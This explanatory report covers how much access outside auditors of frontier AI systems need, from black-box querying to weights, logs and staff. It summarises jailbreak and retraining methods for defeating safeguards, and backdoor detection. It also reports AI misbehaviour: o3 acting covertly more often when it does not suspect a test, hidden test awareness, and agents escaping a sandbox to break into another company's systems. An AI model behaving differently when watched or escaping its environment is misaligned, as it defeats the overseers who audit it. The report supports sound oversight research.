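# Selective disclosure and access rights in auditing advanced AI systems

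## Why transparency is not the same as full disclosure

In an audit of an AI system, an outside person or body, the auditor, independently checks claims about the system or its developer against evidence and a stated standard. A developer may claim, for example, that its model refuses to help anyone build a biological weapon, or that its security would stop a thief from copying the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition for "frontier" developers, whose systems are at most a year behind the state of the art. Such an audit must also rest on deep and secure access to non-public information.

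An audit involves four parties. The developer holds nearly all the evidence. It usually shares evidence with outsiders only under a private contract, and it can influence the timing, the scope and what the auditor may publish. The auditor examines the evidence and reaches a conclusion. A government may write the standard, order the audit, run its own tests or receive the full report. The public, which here includes customers, investors and insurers, lives with the consequences and normally reads only a summary. Some well-known testers have not counted themselves as auditors. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, once published a note clarifying that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight. "Evaluator" is a safer word for a body that only runs tests.

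### What there is to inspect

A language model is a large calculation that turns text into more text. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a particular input. Before producing each word or piece of a word, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. These output probabilities show how close it came to a different answer. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer and which the developer may hide from users.

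Other evidence comes from how the model was developed, tested and used. Training checkpoints are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training, so an auditor can look for when a behaviour first appeared. Training data is the text, images and other material the model learned from. Logs record what the system did in tests or in use. Internal reports include the developer's own test results, accounts of incidents and the documents behind a decision to release the model. Brundage and colleagues add compute allocation (how a company divides its computing power among its teams) and interviews with staff.

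An auditor may receive anything from a chat window to unrestricted access to the developer's premises. More access is not automatically better, because each item helps answer only some questions. An auditor cannot learn from a complete copy of the weights who approved the release or what warnings they had read, or determine from the minutes of the release meeting whether a clever prompt can get past the model's refusals.

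### Transparency as a relation

It helps to treat transparency as a relation between what is shown, to whom, and for which judgement. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) formally defines a system as transparent to a person in a given role to the degree that the system's structure provides answers to that role's legitimate questions. The paper's case is an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adopting it. A rejected candidate asks why they were rejected, a recruiter asks how the tool produced its scores, and an auditor asks whether all candidates get equal treatment. An answer to one of these questions may not help with the others. The information also has to exist and be accessible to the person asking. If nothing in the process holds the answer, even a well-written explanation will be an approximation at best and may mislead.

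Brännström and colleagues set aside whether the person can understand the answer. In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) focus on that question. They argue that an organisation can hand over all its documentation, procedures and code and still not be transparent if the relevant audience cannot make sense of them. In their view, accountability needs a critical audience, meaning people with the interest and skill to question what they see. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) quotes a 2021 definition by Cobbe and colleagues, which adds that the information should be proportionate to the transparency the situation is likely to require.

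Selective disclosure means showing particular information to particular parties for a stated purpose and withholding the rest. Maximal disclosure would show everything to everyone, with no stated purpose. Under the relational definition, selective disclosure can be entirely transparent for one judgement and opaque for another, so saying only that a company "is transparent" is incomplete without specifying the judgement.

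How much a developer needs to disclose about training data depends on the purpose of the disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts data disclosure into four levels, from lowest to highest: a written description of the data and its sources, a yes-or-no service that reports whether a given document was in the training set, access to part of the data, and access to all of it. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book can't tell from a summary that lists "books" among the sources. The yes-or-no service would answer her question without giving her the full dataset. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for a mismatch between a law's stated goal and the disclosures it requires. They find one in California's training-data law, which requires high-level summaries from developers.

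### Reasons for holding things back

The most obvious reason to limit disclosure is misuse, since material that lets an auditor measure a dangerous ability may also let someone else use it. In November 2026, OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Publishing that model's weights would permanently undo that restriction, because nobody could recall the copies.

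Companies may also withhold information to protect trade secrets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), a yearly scoring of what AI companies publish, suggests that companies which invest heavily in computing power may deliberately keep quiet about it because they see it as a competitive advantage. Of the thirteen companies scored, only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, stated how much computing went into the final training run. Their disclosures show that a firm can publish the figure and stay in business. They are weaker evidence about the largest developers, since IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million and has less to protect than a company spending far more.

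Personal data raises a different difficulty because disclosure can harm people other than the developer and the auditor. Suppose a developer says that it removed private details from its training data. Publishing the whole dataset would let anyone check this claim, but it would also expose people whose details the developer had missed.

Publishing a test can also spoil it, because once a model has trained on the questions and answers, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Some test designers put unusual marker strings in their files so that developers can find the material and filter it out of their training data, but this works only if developers do the filtering. None of the thirteen companies in the Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it advertised.

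The last reason is that full disclosure can bury the information that matters. An organisation that must open its records can print hundreds of reams of paper and leave the reader to find the one important page. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, responded to a milder form of this problem in research by proposing "intelligent openness", which means that data should be accessible, intelligible, assessable and reusable. *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), a post written on the Society's behalf, says that large-scale disclosure usually cannot achieve this and puts the cost of preparing data properly at between 1 and 10 percent of research funding. *A decadal view of biodiversity informatics* reprints the Society's definitions, which state that data must be differentiated for different audiences.

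Most of these reasons justify keeping information from the public, but they are much weaker reasons to keep it from an auditor who works under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired security testers. A developer may also be able to prove some facts cryptographically without handing over the material. The worry about spoiled tests also gives the auditor a reason to keep test questions from the developer.

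### O'Neill on trust

In the BBC's Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued against equating openness with trustworthiness. Her subject was British hospitals, schools, universities and police forces, which by then published many targets, league tables and reports. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), which excerpts the lectures, argues that the enemy of trust is deception rather than secrecy, since patients trust doctors who keep their confidences. Transparency destroys secrecy but may not reduce deception. It can even make matters worse, because people who know that everything they write will become public have a motive to massage the truth, and head teachers write references so bland that they convey nothing.

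O'Neill argues that being able to trace a specific claim to a specific source and run some checks on it supports trust. Few people can do this themselves with a hospital, let alone with an AI company. She therefore calls for "intelligent accountability", in which institutions give an account of their work to people who have the time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. This closely resembles an audit, though she was scathing about the audits of her day, which measured whatever was easy to measure and rewarded institutions for focusing on those measures.

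One part of the argument is weak. O'Neill observes that trust seemed to fall as transparency increased, but she also doubts that the polls show any real fall in trust, so the coincidence is weak evidence. Her point about checking does not depend on it. That point also does not excuse a secretive developer, because she grants that some secrecy does support deception, and a company that blocks every check gives outsiders no good reason to trust it. She openly accepts one drawback of her position, which is that the public must now place some trust in the auditor, with no complete answer to the question of who checks the auditor.

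### Ananny and Crawford on seeing and knowing

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people who call for transparency assume a chain in which observation produces insight, insight becomes knowledge, and knowledge makes it possible to govern. They list ten places where this chain can fail.

Several limits of transparency bear directly on AI audits. People may see all of a system without understanding it. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the design could not say precisely where the fault lay. People who understand a system may still lack the power to change it, since exposure only works on those who are vulnerable to it, and some industries have carried on untroubled after critics publicly described their practices. Disclosure can also go out of date, because a full set of code and data is a snapshot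 of a system that its owner may change the following week. Finally, there are options between total secrecy and total openness. WikiLeaks published a whole database of Afghan war records, while Edward Snowden gave his documents to journalists and let them decide what the public needed to see.

"Seeing without Knowing", by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, recommends looking across a system as well as inside it, at the people, institutions and data that make it work. Applied to AI developers, this favours access to records and staff as well as to the model. Ananny and Crawford argue that inspecting a system is insufficient, but they concede that access to code may be necessary. They are also warier than O'Neill of expert judges, because professions protect their exclusivity and may make a show of openness to shore up their own authority. A small circle of approved auditors could behave the same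 way.

### The case for openness

Any reason for confidentiality can also be used as an excuse. An outsider who hears that a test result is too sensitive to publish cannot easily tell whether publishing it would help an attacker or embarrass the company. Redactions in audit reports raise the same doubt. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings.

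What companies choose to publish fits that suspicion. Twelve of the thirteen companies in the Index disclosed tests of what their models could do, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because capability scores sell the product, while risk findings may invite lawsuits. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among companies that sell AI to public bodies, whose fact sheets include intended use more consistently than technical detail or evaluation results. This shows that self-reporting leaves gaps in the information an auditor would most want, though it doesn't prove concealment in any particular case.

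Sharing confidential information with a chosen auditor only partly solves the problem. A developer that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one or define the scope to exclude awkward questions. Even an honest auditor can miss things. In a small experiment by the Index team, researchers and a software agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 separately searched public sources for relevant disclosures from six companies. On average, the agent found something the researchers had overlooked on 13 of the 100 items per company, and the researchers found something the agent had overlooked on 8. The researchers missed this information even though they were specialists searching published material with a checklist. Publication lets anyone examine the information, and some readers will look where the chosen auditor did not.

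### Measuring what companies publish

The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index is the fullest attempt to measure public disclosure. "Foundation model" is the academic term for a large general-purpose model. Of the Index's 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the model (data, labour and computing), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers scored each company separately on each indicator and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion, then let the companies respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

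Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a point on its o3 model for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can refuse it. OpenAI earned no point for the size of its training data, which was listed as "Not disclosed". Its general statement that it trained on "diverse datasets" also earned no point, because it left the exact methods of acquiring data unclear.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each.

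The drop of about 17 points overstates the change in behaviour. Fifty-five of the indicators were new and only nine carried over unchanged, the researchers had deliberately made several stricter, and the set of companies was different. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from fourteen the year before. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies scored lowest on the basic properties of their training data, averaging 15 percent, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) still describes training data as particularly opaque.

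The Index is limited as a guide to auditing because it measures disclosure to the general public. A developer that gave an auditor every log in confidence would raise its score very little. A few indicators reward something closer to selective disclosure. Eight companies earned a point for describing how they protect their weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues judge that a description at that level reduces security little or not at all. A company can usually also earn a point by stating clearly that a contract forbids it to reveal something.

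### Open weights as a test case

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Anyone with the hardware can then record the activations, retrain the model or try to strip out its safeguards, and no company can refuse permission. This makes "open-weight" models the easiest to judge for some purposes, but disclosing the model itself is not enough for others.

Shen and colleagues explain that even basic facts about training data are extremely hard to verify from a finished model. A model can memorise a passage without reproducing it, and questioning the model cannot establish whether people consented to the use of their data. The developer has to supply that information, and open-weight developers mostly do not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's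 definition requires. Mozilla's counterexample is a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together.

Developers that release their model weights can still disclose little about their safety decisions. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged about 30 on the Index, well below the overall mean. None of them was among the four companies that reported risk evaluations at release. DeepSeek, whose R1 model anyone can examine, scored zero on monitoring after release and did not disclose the level of risk at which it would withhold a model. Open-weight developers as a group scored higher than closed ones, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the lead, and Writer, which does not release its weights, scored 72.

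## Levels of access an auditor can be given

Auditors describe their access in terms from software testing, which trea system as a box that testers can see into to different degrees. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, such as output probabilities or raw reasoning text. With white-box access, the auditor can examine or use the model's weights, activations and gradients, and may be able to retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, logs, internal test results and staff.

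Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) introduced the last of these terms in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Their account of current practice is now out of date. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outsiders who tested leading AI systems had only black-box access, sometimes with a short published description of the model. The authors feared that this would become a norm, and they pointed out that Google had told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better checks than direct access to source code. Their comparison of what each kind of access makes possible has held up better. Black-, grey- and white-box access are successive levels, and each permits all the tests of the one below. Outside-the-box access is separate from these levels, since an auditor can read every document a company holds without being able to prompt its model.

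### Black-box access

The auditor receives a chat window or, more usefully, an API (application programming interface), which lets the auditor's software send thousands of prompts. With this access, the auditor can run sets of test questions, try to talk the model out of its refusals, and use a program to search for harmful prompts by trial and error. The auditor can also develop an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, were developed this way.

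What an auditor can learn depends on which version of the model they test. The public version has been through safety training and usually sits behind classifiers, which are separate filters that screen prompts and answers. If it declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists several things a developer can add to black-box access, including a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse, earlier training checkpoints, and the ability to turn the filters on or off.

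A black-box test can prove that a failure exists, because one harmful answer is enough, but it can't rule out failures, because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts and has to guess which ones matter. Black-box testing is a poor way to look for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They also warn that a model's explanation of its answer is often not the real reason for it.

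Black-box access exposes the least, but people can still use an ordinary API to extract training data or train an imitation of the model (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

### Grey-box access

Output probabilities help most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a forbidden one-word answer once in every 10,000 tries. The chance of missing it in *n* independent tries is 0.9999 to the power *n*, so an auditor who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor who sees the probabilities can read the 0.01 percent directly from a single query. Longer answers are harder because the same harmful content can be worded in many ways, but the probabilities still reduce the number of samples needed for a precise estimate.

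They also speed up the search for prompts that defeat the safeguards. A program can change a few words, check whether a compliant answer has become more likely, and keep the change if it has. With black-box access, the same program might get only refusals, which wouldn't show whether its changes were helping.

Raw reasoning text fits best at this level because developers often hide it from users, although Charnock and colleagues classify it as black-box access. It can show that a model had an answer but deliberately withheld it, which an auditor might otherwise mistake for inability. The text is good evidence of what the model wrote before answering but weaker evidence of what caused the answer, so innocent-looking reasoning doesn't rule out an unwritten cause.

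The added risk is partly commercial. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that outsiders can infer details of a closed model's size and architecture from its output probabilities. Sharing a safety filter's scores is also a security risk, because they would help attackers as well as auditors find the filter's weak points.

### White-box access

Gradients measure how the model's output would shift if each part of the input, or each weight, changed slightly. An auditor who has them can calculate which changes to a prompt would most weaken a refusal, instead of relying on trial and error. Some of the resulting prompts look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. The auditor can also alter the model's activations directly instead of changing the prompt, which researchers call a latent-space attack. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures, including backdoors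 and deception, are easier to find this way because the model's internal layers represent concepts more abstractly than its input text does.

An auditor can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and check them for pandering. A white-box auditor can train a small program, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no probe could do this, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics. Most real cases are less clear than this example. A probe may fail because it is weak, and a capable model's activations will usually encode what a user has said about politics whether or not the model panders.

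Retraining lets an auditor test what a model could do in other hands. Several studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that retraining on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety training. A developer may therefore be right that its product refuses to help with weapons, even though someone who stole a copy could retrain it to help. Casper and colleagues treat retraining as a white-box technique, but Charnock and colleagues put retraining on the evaluator's own data under grey-box access, and companies have offered it through an API without revealing the model's internals. Two audit reports that both mention "grey-box access" may therefore describe quite different permissions.

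White-box access has limits even when it is complete. *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, concludes that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss. It also warns that thoroughly examining a model with hundreds of billions of weights is very expensive, and it recommends checking the training data as well. Researchers can't yet read a large model's full workings from its activations, so a failure to find problems depends on the tools as well as the model.

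White-box access also exposes the most about a model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model itself, and activations and gradients can help an outsider reconstruct parts of it. Casper and colleagues proposed a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

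### Outside-the-box access

Here the auditor receives documents, code, data and conversations with staff. Some problems are easier to find in this material than in the model. Researchers who went through widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual content, including child-abuse material, that others had overlooked. Records of how a developer trained its model can help an auditor choose tests. For instance, if the people who rated the model's answers during training came from a narrow group, the auditor knows which social biases to look for. The developer's test results show what it has already tested, and its retraining code can save an auditor weeks of work.

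This is also the only kind of access that supports claims about the company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Examples include whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Some of the most severe risks may also arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Apollo cites a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened well before outsiders usually test a model, so a test of the finished version could not have caught it.

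An auditor who has only documents can learn what the developer intended or believed, but the system may behave differently. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

The material can reveal how a company selects its data, where its safeguards are weak and how it protects its servers. Charnock and colleagues add that an auditor who works for several developers could carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues had argued two years earlier that employees may pose a greater risk of this than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

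*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations have been done without access to developers' live internal systems. In October, however, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was starting to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements gave less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

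Casper and colleagues concluded from their comparison that readers can't interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditor had, and that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than black-box access alone. They called the deeper kinds of access "necessary but not sufficient" for rigour, because an auditor with every permission may still be incompetent or beholden to the company. Auditors are still calling for their access to be disclosed. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which lists openness about the nature of an evaluator's access as a condition.

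### The taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues

Charnock and colleagues describe access along three dimensions, because the box metaphor leaves out time and lumps together everything outside the model. Model access ranges from none before release, through black-box and grey-box, to white-box. Model information covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's internal tests and its safeguards. A developer can disclose a minimal, substantial or comprehensive amount of each. The third dimension is the time the evaluator gets. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week.

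These dimensions affect one another. Extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator who has only a few days to read it. Output probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because they give precise results from fewer samples. But more access on one dimension doesn't generally make up for less on another. For example, an evaluator with black-box access may miss a backdoor even after reading the full training dataset.

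Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three access levels and match each to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, outside evaluators should have adequate access, information and time, as appropriate to the risk and the method. The glossary in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice is what developers accept as the best method at the time, and the state of the art goes beyond it.

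| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, raw reasoning, checkpoints, helpful-only version, filters on or off | Outline of training topics, the model's standing instructions and tools, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | AL1, plus output probabilities, filter responses, control of sampling, retraining on the evaluator's data | AL1, plus detailed settings and a description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
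| AL3 | AL2, plus activations, gradients, direct access to the filters, retraining towards a goal the evaluator sets | AL2, plus breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models and AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability. They would reserve AL3 for cases such as a step-change in capability where the release decision depends on the result. They think leading companies could offer AL2 now.

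The levels are useful shorthand, but their match with the Code is disputable. The Code's list of adequate access includes activations and gradients "as appropriate", and Charnock and colleagues place both in AL3. Under the Code, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, which suggests that AL1 will often fall short. Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code is open to interpretation and that even the state of the art may not be enough to comply with it. They also relied on public information about what companies offered at the time. Because the Code defines best practice by what developers accept, the levels will need to change as practice changes, and the agreements of October and November 2026 may already have changed it. The mapping is best read as a proposal about what the Code should mean, which is a separate matter from the Code's legal force.

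### O'Neil's defence of black-box auditing

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, answered Casper and colleagues in *Black box auditing is fine*, a February 2024 post on her blog, mathbabe. They had complained that black-box auditors must guess which inputs matter. O'Neil replied that she uses all the historical data she can get, so she sees how the system treated actual people. They had also complained that such auditors can't trace a fault to its source. She agreed, but said an auditor's job is only to decide whether something is going wrong, for example whether a health algorithm treats Black patients badly. She argued that someone who is also paid to make repairs has a reason to find faults, or to find only the ones that can be repaired. She doesn't care about bad reasoning behind fair results as long as the system *consistently* passes a good set of discrimination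 tests.

O'Neil is right about many harms. If the complaint is that a lender turns down one group more often than another, the harm consists of the decisions, and an auditor with enough of them can measure it. Goyal and colleagues reach a similar view from their experiments, since the outputs already contain any gap between two groups' average results. But O'Neil's method uses more than black-box access, because historical records of real decisions are outside-the-box material. The company that supplies them could leave some out unless a regulator insists on the full set.

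Her argument depends on the word "consistently". A good test record predicts future behaviour only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and some recent models can tell the difference. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages speculating that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. A black-box auditor can't edit the reasoning, and would have recorded the better behaviour without knowing why it occurred.

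Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness inside its Mythos Preview model, using probes and a tool that turns activations into text. It found unspoken awareness in 6.5 percent of cases, while the model wrote down its suspicion in only 0.8 percent. These figures are uncertain because the tools infer awareness from activations and can be wrong. Apollo Research also has an interest in the outcome, since it would use the access it is asking for. But the o3 experiment changed the behaviour in both directions, which is hard to explain if the model's beliefs about testing made no difference.

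O'Neil's reliance on historical data partly avoids this problem, because the records come from real use. But they are available only after people have used the system. That delay may be acceptable for a lending algorithm, where a regulator can order compensation, but it is much less acceptable for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, which has to be audited before people use it.

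### Fitting the access to the question

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, bases access on the purpose of the assessment. It distinguishes assessors who confirm a developer's own tests from those who apply their own methods and those who lend expertise the developer lacks. To repeat a developer's test, an assessor may need a near-identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. An assessor reviewing whether the test measures the right thing needs the documents but may not need the model. An assessor trying to defeat the safeguards needs a model with those safeguards in place, and benefits from a list of known weaknesses. In each case the Forum would have developers provide "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and weights.

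The principle is sound, but it leaves open who decides what the minimum is. The Forum speaks for companies that would be audited, and Casper and colleagues observe that developers have strong incentives to limit access. An auditor may also discover halfway through that the question has changed. Apollo Research proposes that if a developer's own staff used a certain kind of access in their tests, outsiders should get the equivalent unless the developer can show that they don't need it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outside assessments should work and names the depth of access as a central difficulty.

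A single concern can raise several questions that require different kinds of access. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) considers models that might try to subvert their own developers. It says a developer must be able to claim that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would notice it in the model's reasoning. An auditor would need training records to check the first claim, the model for the second, logs for the third, and both the raw reasoning and the monitoring system for the fourth. The table takes the same approach to five common audit questions and lists the least access that would allow a useful answer to each.

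| Audit question | Least access needed | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Does a hiring tool score men and women differently on average? | Black-box, with many queries | The gap lies in the outputs, but a handful of them would give an unreliable average |
| Can a user get past the released model's refusals? | Black-box, with the real safeguards switched on | A version without the safeguards would not show whether they work; even with them, failing to break through proves little |
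| What could the model do if someone removed its safeguards? | Permission to retrain it, ideally starting from a helpful-only version | The public version's refusals hide what it is able to do |
| Does the model behave well only because it recognises a test? | White-box: reading and altering activations, as well as raw reasoning | The model may not write its suspicion down |
| Did the developer follow its own safety rules when it released the model? | Outside-the-box: internal test results, decision records and staff interviews | Nothing in the model records who approved the release or what they knew |

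## Measuring how much access an audit needs

Most claims about how much access an audit needs rest on argument or on a single striking case. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, published an attempt to measure it. They think the dispute over access overlooks two other limits on an auditor, which are data, meaning the number of queries the auditor may put to the model, and computing power. If extra queries could make up for not seeing a model's internals, the developer could allow more queries and keep the internals private.

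### The method

The researcher first picks a property to audit, such as the difference between a lender's approval rates for two groups, and a score for how well an auditor measures it. The researcher then builds a stand-in for the auditor, again called a probe, which is a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor could obtain and returns a verdict. The researcher trains the probe on examples whose correct verdicts are known and tests it on others.

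Next, the researcher chooses several levels of access, data and compute and trains a fresh probe for every combination. Trying several probe designs and keeping the best score makes the researcher less likely to mistake a poor design for a shortage of resources. Finally, the researcher connects the combinations that earned the same score to form "level curves", which are like contour lines on a map. If one curve connects a combination of much access and few queries with one of little access and many queries, the auditor can substitute one resource for the other, and the curve shows how much of one replaces a given amount of the other. If the score stays flat as access increases, the extra access doesn't help.

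Goyal and colleagues did this for three audit tasks. In each, they started with access to only the model's answer, then added its output probabilities or raw score, then its hidden layers one at a time, working back from the output. A hidden layer is one stage of the calculation between input and output. The researchers measured compute by the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the probe.

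| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average results | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect an answer that belongs to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a lie | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

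The method is meant for researchers in a controlled setting, since it requires every level of access as well as the right answers. Its scores are lower bounds, because a better audit technique might do more with the same resources.

### Fairness gaps

A fairness gap here is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a lender approves 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for a wide gap and others for a narrow one. They then measured how far the probe's estimates were from the true gaps.

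Data and compute mattered most. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The finding about data reflects ordinary sampling error. The simplest way to estimate a gap is to query equal numbers from both groups and subtract one approval rate from the other. With 50 queries per group, the standard error of that estimate can be as large as 0.10, so a lender with no gap could easily seem to have a large one. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 can take 5,000 queries per group, and seeing the hidden layers does little to make up for a smaller sample.

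The finding about compute is harder to apply elsewhere. Each audited classifier takes five numbers as input and, going by its published dimensions, has 865 parameters. The largest probe was more than 200 times the size of the model it audited, a ratio nobody could match with a leading language model. The probes also learned from 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps the researchers knew, and a working auditor has no such collection.

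### Swapped answers

In the second task, the auditor asks how the model would treat one applicant, and a dishonest developer returns the model's answer for someone else. The probe has to classify whether an answer belongs to the question asked.

Goyal and colleagues scored this task with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). A detector gives each answer a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen swapped answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A detector that guesses gets 0.50 and a perfect one gets 1.

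When the probe saw only the model's predictions, its AUROC stayed near 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. A "yes" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to, so the probe would have to learn the whole model to notice anything wrong. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, added another 0.05, probably because it retains details of the applicant that later layers have discarded. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

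These numbers depend on how carefully the developer cheats. The researchers chose each substitute so that the model was about as confident in the false answer as in the true one. In a cruder version, they took the nearest input with the opposite answer. Those inputs tended to be borderline cases with unusually low confidence, so the raw score alone was enough to catch them almost perfectly. The experiment also leaves out other ways of catching a swap, such as putting the same question through the developer's public product and comparing the answers. A developer might also try to fake the internal numbers, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a single answer.

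### Lies by language models

The third task used real language models and an existing collection of labelled transcripts. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instructions.

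Access to hidden layers mattered more than the amount of data or the size of the probe, and one layer was enough for a large gain. The hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with the models' output probabilities but no hidden layers reached 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts. With one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 from 100 transcripts, a thirtieth of the data, and 0.98 from 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the best neural probes in almost every case.

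The trade-off between data and access varied between models. Audit quality using only the reply text ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma. Mistral's model was also the only one for which more data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

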